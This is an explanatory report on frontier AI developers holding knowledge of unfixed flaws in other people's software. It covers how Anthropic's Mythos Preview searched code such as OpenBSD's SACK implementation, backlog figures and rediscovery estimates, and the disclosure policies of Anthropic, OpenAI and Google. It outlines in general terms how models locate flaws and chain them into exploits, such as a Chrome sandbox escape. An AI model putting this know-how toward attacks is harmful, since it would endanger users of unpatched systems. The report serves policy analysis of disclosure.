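# Frontier AI developers as holders of knowledge about flaws in other people's software

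## What is vulnerability knowledge, and how do AI developers come to hold it?

Every large program contains mistakes. Most are a nuisance, but some let an outsider make the software do things its owner did not intend, such as open private files, hand over control of a machine, or stop working. These mistakes are called vulnerabilities, or flaws for short. Someone who learns of a flaw before the software's maker does can report it so that the maker repairs it, or keep quiet and use it, sell it, or save it for later.

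For decades, few people knew of serious flaws in other people's software, because finding them took rare skill and long hours. In 2026 that group grew to include Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, which is a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models, like Google and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in other organisations' software, including every major operating system and web browser. Almost none had a fix yet. The findings gave a private company vulnerability knowledge, meaning it knew that particular programs had particular flaws and, in many cases, how to trigger them and how much damage they could do. Software of this kind runs banks, hospitals and power grids.

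### One flaw, from 1998 to 2026

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run on it. In 1998 its developers added selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets a computer tell a sender which pieces of a transmission went missing, so that the sender repeats only those. The new code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a hostile message with an absurd starting number could therefore satisfy two conditions that should never both be true, and the core of the operating system would then try to write to an invalid address and crash.

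The people who look after an open-source project like OpenBSD are its maintainers; a company that sells software is a vendor. A vulnerability that they do not yet know about, or have not fixed, is a zero-day. (Some writers use the word more narrowly. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, keep it for flaws that the maintainers do not know about at all.)

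The SACK flaw remained a zero-day for 27 years, even though researchers had inspected the code. After Netflix found networking flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, Plevinsky and Vainshtein, two researchers at the security company Check Point, examined several implementations of SACK, including OpenBSD's. They published a different flaw in the same feature, CVE-2019-8460, in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (2019). A CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability, so that everyone dealing with it can be sure they mean the same one.

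Mythos Preview found the older mistake in early 2026, and Anthropic reported it to the OpenBSD developers. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines the finder as the party that identifies a flaw, the reporter as the one that notifies the vendor, and the deployer as the one that must install the fix. Anthropic was both finder and reporter. A coordinator sometimes acts as an intermediary between the parties, a role CERT/CC has filled since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately first and the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a usual limit of 90 days before the company publishes.

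The repair, or patch, took three lines of code. An OpenBSD developer announced it on 20 March (bluhm, 2026, *OpenBSD Errata*), but the patch file is dated 25 March (OpenBSD, 2026). The notice at the top of the file gives the project's own number, erratum 025, but no CVE. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to issue a security advisory, so a count of CVEs will miss some repaired flaws.

A patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it, which CERT/CC treats as a separate phase called deployment. OpenBSD has a tool that fetches ready-made updates for common hardware, but owners of other hardware must compile the corrected source code themselves. Anthropic published an explanation of how the flaw worked on 7 April, about two weeks after the patch file's date, so any machine that had not been updated by then had a publicly described weakness.

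That gap matters more than it used to. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use that to build an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect such as control of a machine. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Anthropic's team gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked out 40 as promising and built working exploits for more than half of those, including one that took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

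Carlini and colleagues call the OpenBSD flaw the most critical they found in that system and point out that an attacker could use it to crash machines repeatedly. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, treats it as less serious, noting that the OpenBSD developers classed the patch as a reliability fix and that the crash has probably never happened outside a test. Both accounts can be right, because the flaw could take a firewall offline but nobody has shown that it gives an intruder control of one.

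### Who held such knowledge before AI

Vendors learn of flaws in their products through their own testing and other people's reports. Until a vendor ships a patch for a flaw, it knows something about its customers' machines that the customers do not. Independent researchers and security firms look for flaws in other people's products to earn fees, rewards or a reputation. Check Point's work on SACK is a typical example. Brokers buy flaws and exploits and resell them, mainly to governments. They depend on secrecy, because reporting a flaw to the vendor would soon make it worthless to buyers.

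Intelligence agencies find and buy software flaws, and use them to break into the systems of the people and states they watch. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's internal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability it holds or keep it secret. Officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations against the danger to everyone who runs the software.

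All of these holders depended on scarce human experts. They also had automated tools, especially fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it. But a fuzzer does not read the code, and someone still had to work out what a crash meant.

### How a model searches

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple set-up. They put a copy of the program and its source code into a container, an environment cut off from the internet and other systems, and start the model there with a short request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where it might fail, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging tools or revising the hypothesis as often as necessary. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw, with steps to reproduce it and a small demonstration. For almost all the flaws they describe, nobody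 intervened after the first request.

A big project has thousands of files, so the researchers first have the model rate how likely each one is to contain a flaw, from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that processes raw data from the internet, or checks who is logging in, gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy works on a different file, so they are less likely to all report the same bug. A final copy reviews each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.

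Running the program helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it should not, and a standard tool called Address Sanitizer detects these automatically. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, Carlini and colleagues counted every one as a true positive. Ben Asher and colleagues, who describe the same project, credit the model with 22 vulnerabilities and concede that some of the reports had no bearing on security. A crash can be real but useless to an attacker. Address Sanitizer does not detect errors of logic, such as a login check that a visitor can skip, so the model's claims about them are harder to check.

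The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the real cost is the total for all the runs. The team also spent roughly $10,000 running the model several hundred times over FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on, and found a flaw that had been there since 2010. By Anthropic's count, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues do not rate that flaw as critical, and they doubt that anyone could easily exploit it.

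The larger change in April was in writing exploits. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues had reported that Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. They took this as good news for defenders but warned that this advantage would not last. A month later, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits in a rerun of the test. The exploits targeted a test copy of Firefox without the sandbox that would contain such an attack in real use. In another test, across roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained complete control of a program's execution in ten up-to-date targets, while Opus 4.6 had managed none. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model to write exploits, and that the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning.

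Nearly all these figures come from the company that sells the model, and one has already fallen. In April, outside contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. By Anthropic's May 2026 update to *Project Glasswing*, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If that rate holds, more than a third of the flaws the model puts in those classes are less severe or not real, though the rest would still be an extraordinary number for any human team to have found.

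### Why the knowledge ends up with the developer

AI developers come to hold this knowledge partly because they need flaws to test their models. A model that reproduces a known vulnerability may have seen it in its training data. A zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, rules that out, so Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days once Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted the standard tests. The Firefox project began the same way. Opus 4.6 did well on old Firefox flaws, but the researchers could not tell how much of that was memory, so they had it search the current version. A developer that tests its models this way collects unfixed flaws in other people's software as a by-product.

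The developer can also use a new model to search for flaws before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview on open-source code for several weeks before the public heard of it, and the company then gave access to selected partners instead of releasing it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports the claim that this was a real lead. In the institute's own hacking exercises and simulated attacks, the model was a step up from earlier frontier models. Such a lead is temporary, and by October 2026 vetted security professionals could apply to use Anthropic's most capable models. But the developer gets a new head start with each model it trains.

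AI developers also have the computing power to search many projects for flaws. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. If each scan cost as much as OpenBSD's, the total would be roughly $20 million. That figure is only illustrative, because projects differ in size and the company has its own computers to run the model on. Few independent researchers, and hardly any volunteer projects, could spend that much on a search that might find nothing.

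Unfixed flaws accumulate because models report results faster than people can deal with them. Each suspected vulnerability a model reports is a finding, and it remains a candidate until somebody confirms it. Triage means reproducing a finding, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. The model reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes, and while three Anthropic researchers were validating and submitting that flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its open-source findings shows that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by 2 November, and the company names human triage as the bottleneck.

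Anthropic could empty the queue by sending out every finding unchecked, and it does send unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wanted its reports in bulk. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers and were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A severe flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic therefore delays reporting some flaws out of consideration for maintainers, and in the meantime it holds knowledge of those flaws.

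### The stored list and the model that can rebuild it

A developer in this position has a set of reports, each of which names the project and the place in the code, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash of each report, which is a string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can recover the report from its hash, but anyone can later use the hash to check that the company has not altered the report. Anthropic keeps the reports themselves, which a thief could copy and the company could hand over or delete. The reports also lose value as people install patches.

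If the company deleted all its findings, it would still have the model and the computers to search the same projects again, and it would probably find many of the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026 because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Duplication is also common outside the company. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Tom's Hardware reported his conclusion that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". The security company VulnCheck likewise expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog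 before the company has reported them.

Torvalds's remark goes too far if it is meant to cover everything a frontier developer knows. The people flooding his list were using whatever tools they could get, and the flaws that more than one of them reported were those that such tools find easily. A flaw that turns up once in a thousand runs of an unreleased model may stay secret for a long time. Even the developer may be unable to find it again on demand, because each search depends partly on luck. A second search would also yield only candidate flaws, and the months of human triage that went into the first list would be lost.

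Limiting what a developer knows requires different measures for the two forms of knowledge. Destroying or locking up the files does not change what the model can find, and anyone else with access to the model and enough money can start their own list. Repairing a flaw addresses both forms. Once the maintainers have corrected the code and owners have installed the patch, the old report can't be used to break into their systems, and a new search of the patched version will not find that flaw.

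## How much do the developers hold, and can anyone else match it?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier AI developer that publishes enough figures for outsiders to estimate how many unfixed flaws it knows about. Its dashboard tracks findings that its Claude models made in open-source software between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026, from first suspicion to patch. It omits the most important figure here, the number of real flaws that the company knows about and the maintainers do not, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly from the other totals.

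### Anthropic's count in November 2026

Anthropic gives the totals below for 2 November. The last column divides each one by an earlier total.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
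| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Six outside firms try to reproduce some of the findings and write a report for maintainers on each one that proves real. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without that check, and these may include false alarms. Direct reports make up 63% of the total, so the 94% confirmation rate does not apply to most of the reports maintainers have received.

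The firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, and maintainers have received 1,862 after review. This means that maintainers haven't heard of at most 4,147 confirmed findings, and the real figure is probably a good deal lower. The firms count a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it. They also count bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code normally can't be reached. Anthropic often learns this only after the maintainer has read the report.

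The public ledger allows a second estimate. It lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it had 7,349 entries on the same day. If every reported finding has an entry, 2,262 entries remain. At most that many findings were waiting to be reported, because Anthropic also keeps withdrawn and duplicate findings on the list. The rest of the 4,147 may be duplicates, bugs nobody will fix, or real flaws that the company has not yet listed.

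Some of the backlog is certainly real. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they have not had the capacity to report. In May, Anthropic said that 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity had not yet been reported, compared with 530 that it had reported.

Subtracting the reviewed candidates and the direct reports leaves a much larger group of about 28,400 findings that no outside firm has examined and no maintainer has seen. Applying the firms' confirmation rate to this group gives an unreliable estimate of nearly 27,000 real flaws. The reviewed findings are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises those of high and critical severity, and the unreviewed ones may include many duplicates.

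The backlog has grown since May, when there were 23,019 candidates. Over the same period, reports rose from 1,596 to 5,087 and patches from 97 to 629, so the share of reports patched rose from 6% to 12%. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic removed duplicates in November.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were less than 90 days old, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. The first reason no longer applies to the reports sent by May, which were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, which is unlikely, about 60% of those reports would still be open. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would lower that share somewhat, but overload now looks like the main explanation. The May update also gave an average of two weeks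 to patch a severe flaw, but that average can only include patched flaws, so it does not show how long the others will stay unpatched.

Maintainers also know about the flaws Anthropic has reported to them and can repair them. But 4,458 of the reported findings had no known patch, and anyone who obtained those reports could exploit the real flaws among them until fixes arrived. The outside firms also know about the flaws they have reviewed, including some that have not been reported.

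### Flaws that the dashboard does not count

The dashboard covers only open-source software. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, used the model on their own systems. By Anthropic's May update, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The partners have good reason to repair their own code and can do so without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. Anthropic does not say in the update how much detail the partners pass back to it.

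Anthropic has also searched commercial products itself. On 27 October 2026 it published a post about an unreleased internal model that had found flaws in widely used software and combined them into five working attacks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), the model chained four flaws to break out of the protected area where Chrome runs web pages. The other attacks let a website read other sites' data in Safari, extracted photos from a locked Android phone over a USB cable, crashed Windows servers, and remotely took full control of certain Linux servers. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google assigned 62 CVEs to the Chrome findings and had patched them all by version 156.

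These results come from Anthropic, and Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that the company offers no evidence that anyone has independently repeated the tests. The Chrome fixes are easier to check because some of Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude. Anthropic says Google has made the Android fix too, but Mynavi News notes that another outlet, The Hacker News, could not find a matching fix in the public record.

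The post also describes past findings. Anthropic waited 45 days after the patches to publish the technical details. The model could have kept searching during that time, and nobody outside the company knows what it has found since.

No comparable tally seems to exist for the other large developers. OpenAI has a bug-hunting agent called Aardvark and a cyber-defence programme called Daybreak. Google has Big Sleep, an agent that looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes patches. Published figures for such tools are scattered. SC Media mentions the launch of Big Sleep in 2024 but doesn't say how many flaws it has found, and reports that Microsoft's Security Copilot helped to find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. Google published a report on AI and vulnerability discovery in September 2026. Its main finding, according to *Google: AI Is Changing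 the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026), was that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

None of those figures shows how many unfixed flaws OpenAI, Google or Microsoft knows about in other people's software. Google and Microsoft also make a lot of software, so some of the flaws their tools find will be in products they can patch themselves. The three companies could each know about far fewer unfixed flaws in other people's software than Anthropic does, or just as many.

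### Can other models find the same flaws?

Anthropic had Mythos Preview before anyone else, but experts disagree about how far ahead that put it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier and David Lie saw no reason to believe that the model was unique, and pointed out that OpenAI was also keeping a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. They objected that Anthropic had shown the model's successes but not how often it raised false alarms, which people would need to know to judge the successes. By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was calling the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true", and he thought there was "something fishy" about the company's data.

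Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about false alarms. Outside firms rejected only 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But the model discards its weaker reports before the firms review any, and the firms start with the findings that look most serious, so the error rate for everything the model produces is still unknown.

Schneier's claim in June that Mythos is no better than its rivals is harder to defend. Showing this would take the data he says is missing, and the existing independent tests point the other way. According to Anthropic's May update, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The lead did not last long, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models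 in UK cyber evaluation*, and the institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Their essay does not describe how Aisle set up its tests, which affects how much the result proves. A tester who already knows about a flaw can point the model at the right file, whereas Anthropic had to search the whole of OpenBSD. If Aisle gave its models that kind of help, it showed that they can recognise such a flaw, which is much easier than finding one among thousands of files.

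Hacktron's *Security research & insights* makes a different case for small models. The company's benchmarks suggest that for most applications, running a smaller model many times finds more of the real flaws than a large frontier model does for the same money. Hacktron sells an AI security reviewer, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound enough. If luck plays a large part in each run, many cheap attempts can beat a few expensive ones. This works only for flaws the smaller model can find at all.

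Anthropic acknowledged in May that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though it said they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. In the first three weeks of a new code-scanning product, customers used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Security professionals made the same argument in June, after the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. Their protest letter had 54 signatories at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and more than 100 by the time the Associated Press reported on it. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories wanted the restriction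 lifted, which gave them a reason to play down Anthropic's lead. But many said they regularly used other companies' models and open-source ones for security audits, so they had some basis for the comparison.

One of the letter's examples seems overrated. Virginia Business reports that the letter named Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, as offering similar abilities. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested Kimi K3, a later model from the same company. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than other open-weight models but was far behind the leading American ones on offensive tasks, and it failed at the hardest levels of exploit writing. It may be closer to them at finding flaws, since the exploit-writing test started from known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

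Open-weight models matter most for exclusivity, because anyone can download them, modify them and run them in private without the developer's permission. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the shorter lag also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open models of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. The Kimi K3 results are a reason for caution about that projection, though a model far behind today's best can still match the best of half a year ago.

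The lag probably understates developers' head start. AISI measures it from a closed model's release, which leaves out the time when only the developer's staff could use the model. The model behind the October attacks had still not been released. Even so, Mynavi News reports that Anthropic ended its October post by claiming that anyone could now develop exploits of this kind without human help. The claim is sweeping, given that it is based on a model nobody else can use, but if it is even roughly right, the company does not expect to be the only one with this ability for long.

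### How long does a flaw stay exclusive?

Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that somebody else already knows about. It matters to anyone who keeps flaws secret, because each rediscovery gives another person the chance to report the flaw or exploit it.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. At the research organisation RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* reports that an average of 6.9 years passed between the first private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such a collection each year. At those rates, a government or a criminal group could stockpile flaws and expect most of them to stay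 undiscovered by others for years.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in the same year. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and other popular software, and concluded that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from the data. RAND studied flaws that people had chosen for secret use, while the other team studied reported flaws in programs that many researchers were searching at once.

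If a developer holds 1,000 flaws and each year other people find a share *r* of the flaws they haven't yet found, the number still unknown to anyone else after *t* years is 1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Share found by others each year (*r*) | Still exclusive after 6 months | Still exclusive after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (about RAND's estimate) | 970 | 940 |
| 20% (top of the Herr team's range) | 894 | 800 |
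| 75% (assumed) | 500 | 250 |

Nobody has measured the rate for flaws found by AI. The 75% in the last row assumes that others find half of the remaining flaws every six months, as might happen if rivals caught up in about the time AISI estimates and then searched the same programs. The duplicate reports that Linus Torvalds complained about suggest that the old rates are now much too low for some software. They do not show how high the new rate is, because they leave out flaws that people found and kept to themselves.

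The formula also wrongly treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 flaws are easy and 200 are hard, and that each year others find 75% of the remaining easy ones but only 6% of the remaining hard ones. After one year, the developer alone still knows about 388 flaws, 188 of them hard. After two years, that total falls to about 227, less than a quarter of the original number, but it includes 177 of the 200 hard flaws.

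Flaws that are hard to find are not always the most harmful, as the OpenBSD case shows. But a flaw that few others can find is worth more to someone who wants to use it in secret, so counting the remaining flaws would exaggerate how much value the store had lost. The calculation also assumes that nobody adds to the store, though a developer can search again with each new model.

A flaw is still dangerous after someone other than the AI developer finds it. If a researcher finds and reports it, a patch may follow. But a criminal has no reason to tell anyone, and the developer may go on believing that it is the only one who knows.

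## What do the developers promise to do with the flaws they find?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic's current rules date from March 2026. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) dates from September 2025 and was unchanged as of mid-July 2026. Google has one disclosure policy for all its researchers. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, adds its own rules, which Google Project Zero (2019) explains in a public FAQ. When the team began a new trial in July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Google's AI bug hunter, Big Sleep, would follow the same rules. A human expert checks Big Sleep's findings before Google reports them, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025).

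| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Open source, and closed source that Anthropic has permission to study | Open source and commercial, including products OpenAI uses | All vendors, on equal terms |
| Human review before reporting | "Generally" | Yes, by a security engineer | Yes, for Big Sleep |
| Time limit for telling the vendor | "As soon as possible" | None | "Immediately" |
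| Publication if there is no patch | After 90 days | No set date, and usually only with the vendor's consent | After 90 days |
| Extension | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | Not applicable | 14 days, if the vendor has scheduled a patch |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days for critical flaws, plus 7 on request | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 45 days later | No set date | 30 days later, for Project Zero and Big Sleep |
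| Who else may learn of it early | An outside coordinator, if the maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days | Emergency response teams and similar bodies, without the vendor's consent | Nobody by default, at Google Project Zero |
| Developer's own use of the software | No rule | OpenAI checks, and alerts its own teams | Google Project Zero gives Google no head start |
| Right to depart from the rules | For a "compelling security-related reason" or in "extenuating circumstances" | At any time | In "extreme circumstances" |

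### When the deadline starts

Anthropic uses the 90-day limit that Google's researchers made common. The 90 days start when the developer reports a flaw, so flaws it has found but not reported have no deadline. Google promises to notify vendors immediately, while Anthropic only aims to do so as soon as possible. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. OpenAI sets no time limit for reporting or publishing.

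Suppose Anthropic's model finds a flaw on 1 January, an outside firm confirms it on 1 March, and Anthropic reports it on 1 July because the maintainers are busy. If nobody writes a patch, the details become public on 29 September, almost nine months after the discovery, and Anthropic has missed no deadline. Its policy would also allow it to hold thousands of confirmed, unreported flaws for months.

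### How much discretion the wording leaves

Anthropic aims to publish on schedule "unless we determine a compelling security-related reason otherwise". It does not define such a reason, and it alone decides whether one exists. The exception most obviously suits a flaw in something like hospital equipment, where owners may need many months to install a patch and early publication would help attackers. But Anthropic does not specify whose security counts, so the wording could also cover a delay requested by an intelligence agency that was using the flaw, though there is no evidence that this has happened. A delay has no maximum length, and Anthropic does not have to tell anyone that it has used the exception. The exception applies only to publication, so it does not justify keeping the flaw from the vendor, but Anthropic could still delay reporting for a long time because there is no time limit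 for it.

Google's term "extreme circumstances" is just as vague, but outsiders can see how Project Zero has applied it. The team lists every deadline it has extended, 10 out of 2,103. The longest extension, for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown, brought that deadline to 216 days. Anthropic's dashboard totals do not include extensions or exceptions.

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained why it avoids deadlines. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. It called its approach "intentionally developer-friendly", but the drawback is that a slow vendor faces no fixed date. OpenAI can still publish without consent if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond, isn't acting diligently or is unlikely to act. It can also publish if doing so is essential to protect its own property or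 the public interest. These terms give OpenAI a great deal of freedom to either wait or publish.

OpenAI also reserves the right to deviate from the policy, and says the text is not a contract and nobody may rely on it. Anthropic has no such disclaimer, but it calls its rules "operating principles" and qualifies most of them with "aim" or "generally". Neither company assigns an outside body to check that it complies, and Google doesn't either.

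Anthropic's rules are also hard to reconcile. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity pointed out in June 2026 that the company aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but also plans to wait 45 days after a patch. If a vendor releases a patch on day 80, Anthropic would publish on day 80 under the first rule and on day 125 under the second. Project Zero would publish on day 110.

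The two sentences are consistent if "details" means a short notice and "full technical details" means everything an attacker would want, but Anthropic does not define either term. Its practice has also varied. It explained the OpenBSD flaw about two weeks after the date on the patch file, but waited the full 45 days before describing the attacks it announced in October. The policy allows a shorter wait when the details are already public, and Anthropic may have thought that OpenBSD's patch had already revealed the flaw.

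### Who else may learn of a flaw before the public does

OpenAI gives itself the most freedom to share flaws with third parties. In "certain circumstances", which it does not define, it may share a flaw without the vendor's consent. The recipients may include computer emergency response teams (CERTs) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. OpenAI may inform them "in addition to, or instead of, the vendor or open source maintainer". The recipients should have a role in receiving, analysing or passing on information about vulnerabilities. A spy agency fits that description badly, although one that analyses flaws in order to use them could claim to qualify.

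OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product itself, and if so alerts the relevant teams. This is sensible, but it lets OpenAI protect itself while the vendor's other customers don't know about the flaw. Project Zero normally denies Google that advantage. Only the team and a few engineers working with it see its reports before publication, unless the flaw is in a Google product. The team also turns down most requests for early access from affected organisations, because it has seen early sharing slow patches and increase the risk of leaks.

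Anthropic commits to bringing in an outside coordinator when a maintainer does not respond, but its policy has no clause that prevents it from telling a government or a customer first, or from protecting its own systems.

### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Anthropic's policy covers flaws that Anthropic discovers, while the partners in Project Glasswing worked under separate agreements. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners at first shared their findings with Anthropic but not with defenders outside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in a widely used product could not freely warn other banks.

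Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to object. On 18 May 2026 the company announced looser terms. In *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), his office welcomed the end of restrictions that it attributed to non-disclosure agreements. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", but confirmed that the partners' agreements contained confidentiality protections, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call them. Anthropic said that partners had asked for the protections because they feared that attackers would target them. That is a good reason for secrecy about a partner's own systems, but a weaker one for secrecy about flaws in software that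 thousands of other organisations also run.

Partners may now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the media or the public, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. They may also share tools and code and say publicly that they belong to the programme, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. The new terms apparently don't require them to share anything.

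The change did not settle the complaint, noted by The Next Web, that a small group of large organisations sees the findings before everyone else. Two weeks later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 additional partners. That widened the group but also increased the number of organisations that could leak or lose what they found.

### Maintainers' requests to slow down

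Many maintainers want Anthropic to pace its reports, although pacing keeps flaws in its private store for longer. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each can take two to eight hours of unpaid work. At that rate, 200 reports would occupy one person full-time for 10 to 40 weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports.

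Robinson was talking about AI-written reports in general, many of which are worthless. Anthropic's are better, but they still take up maintainers' time. In a May passage quoted by longform.social, the company acknowledged that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down. SecurityWeek reports that the company also conceded that even its "relatively slow pace" was adding to an overloaded system.

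In June Anthropic replied that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and work on making reports easier to check. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund Anthropic has since set up, with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each patch is safe to merge. OpenAI's open-ended timelines give maintainers more time to make that decision after they receive a report.

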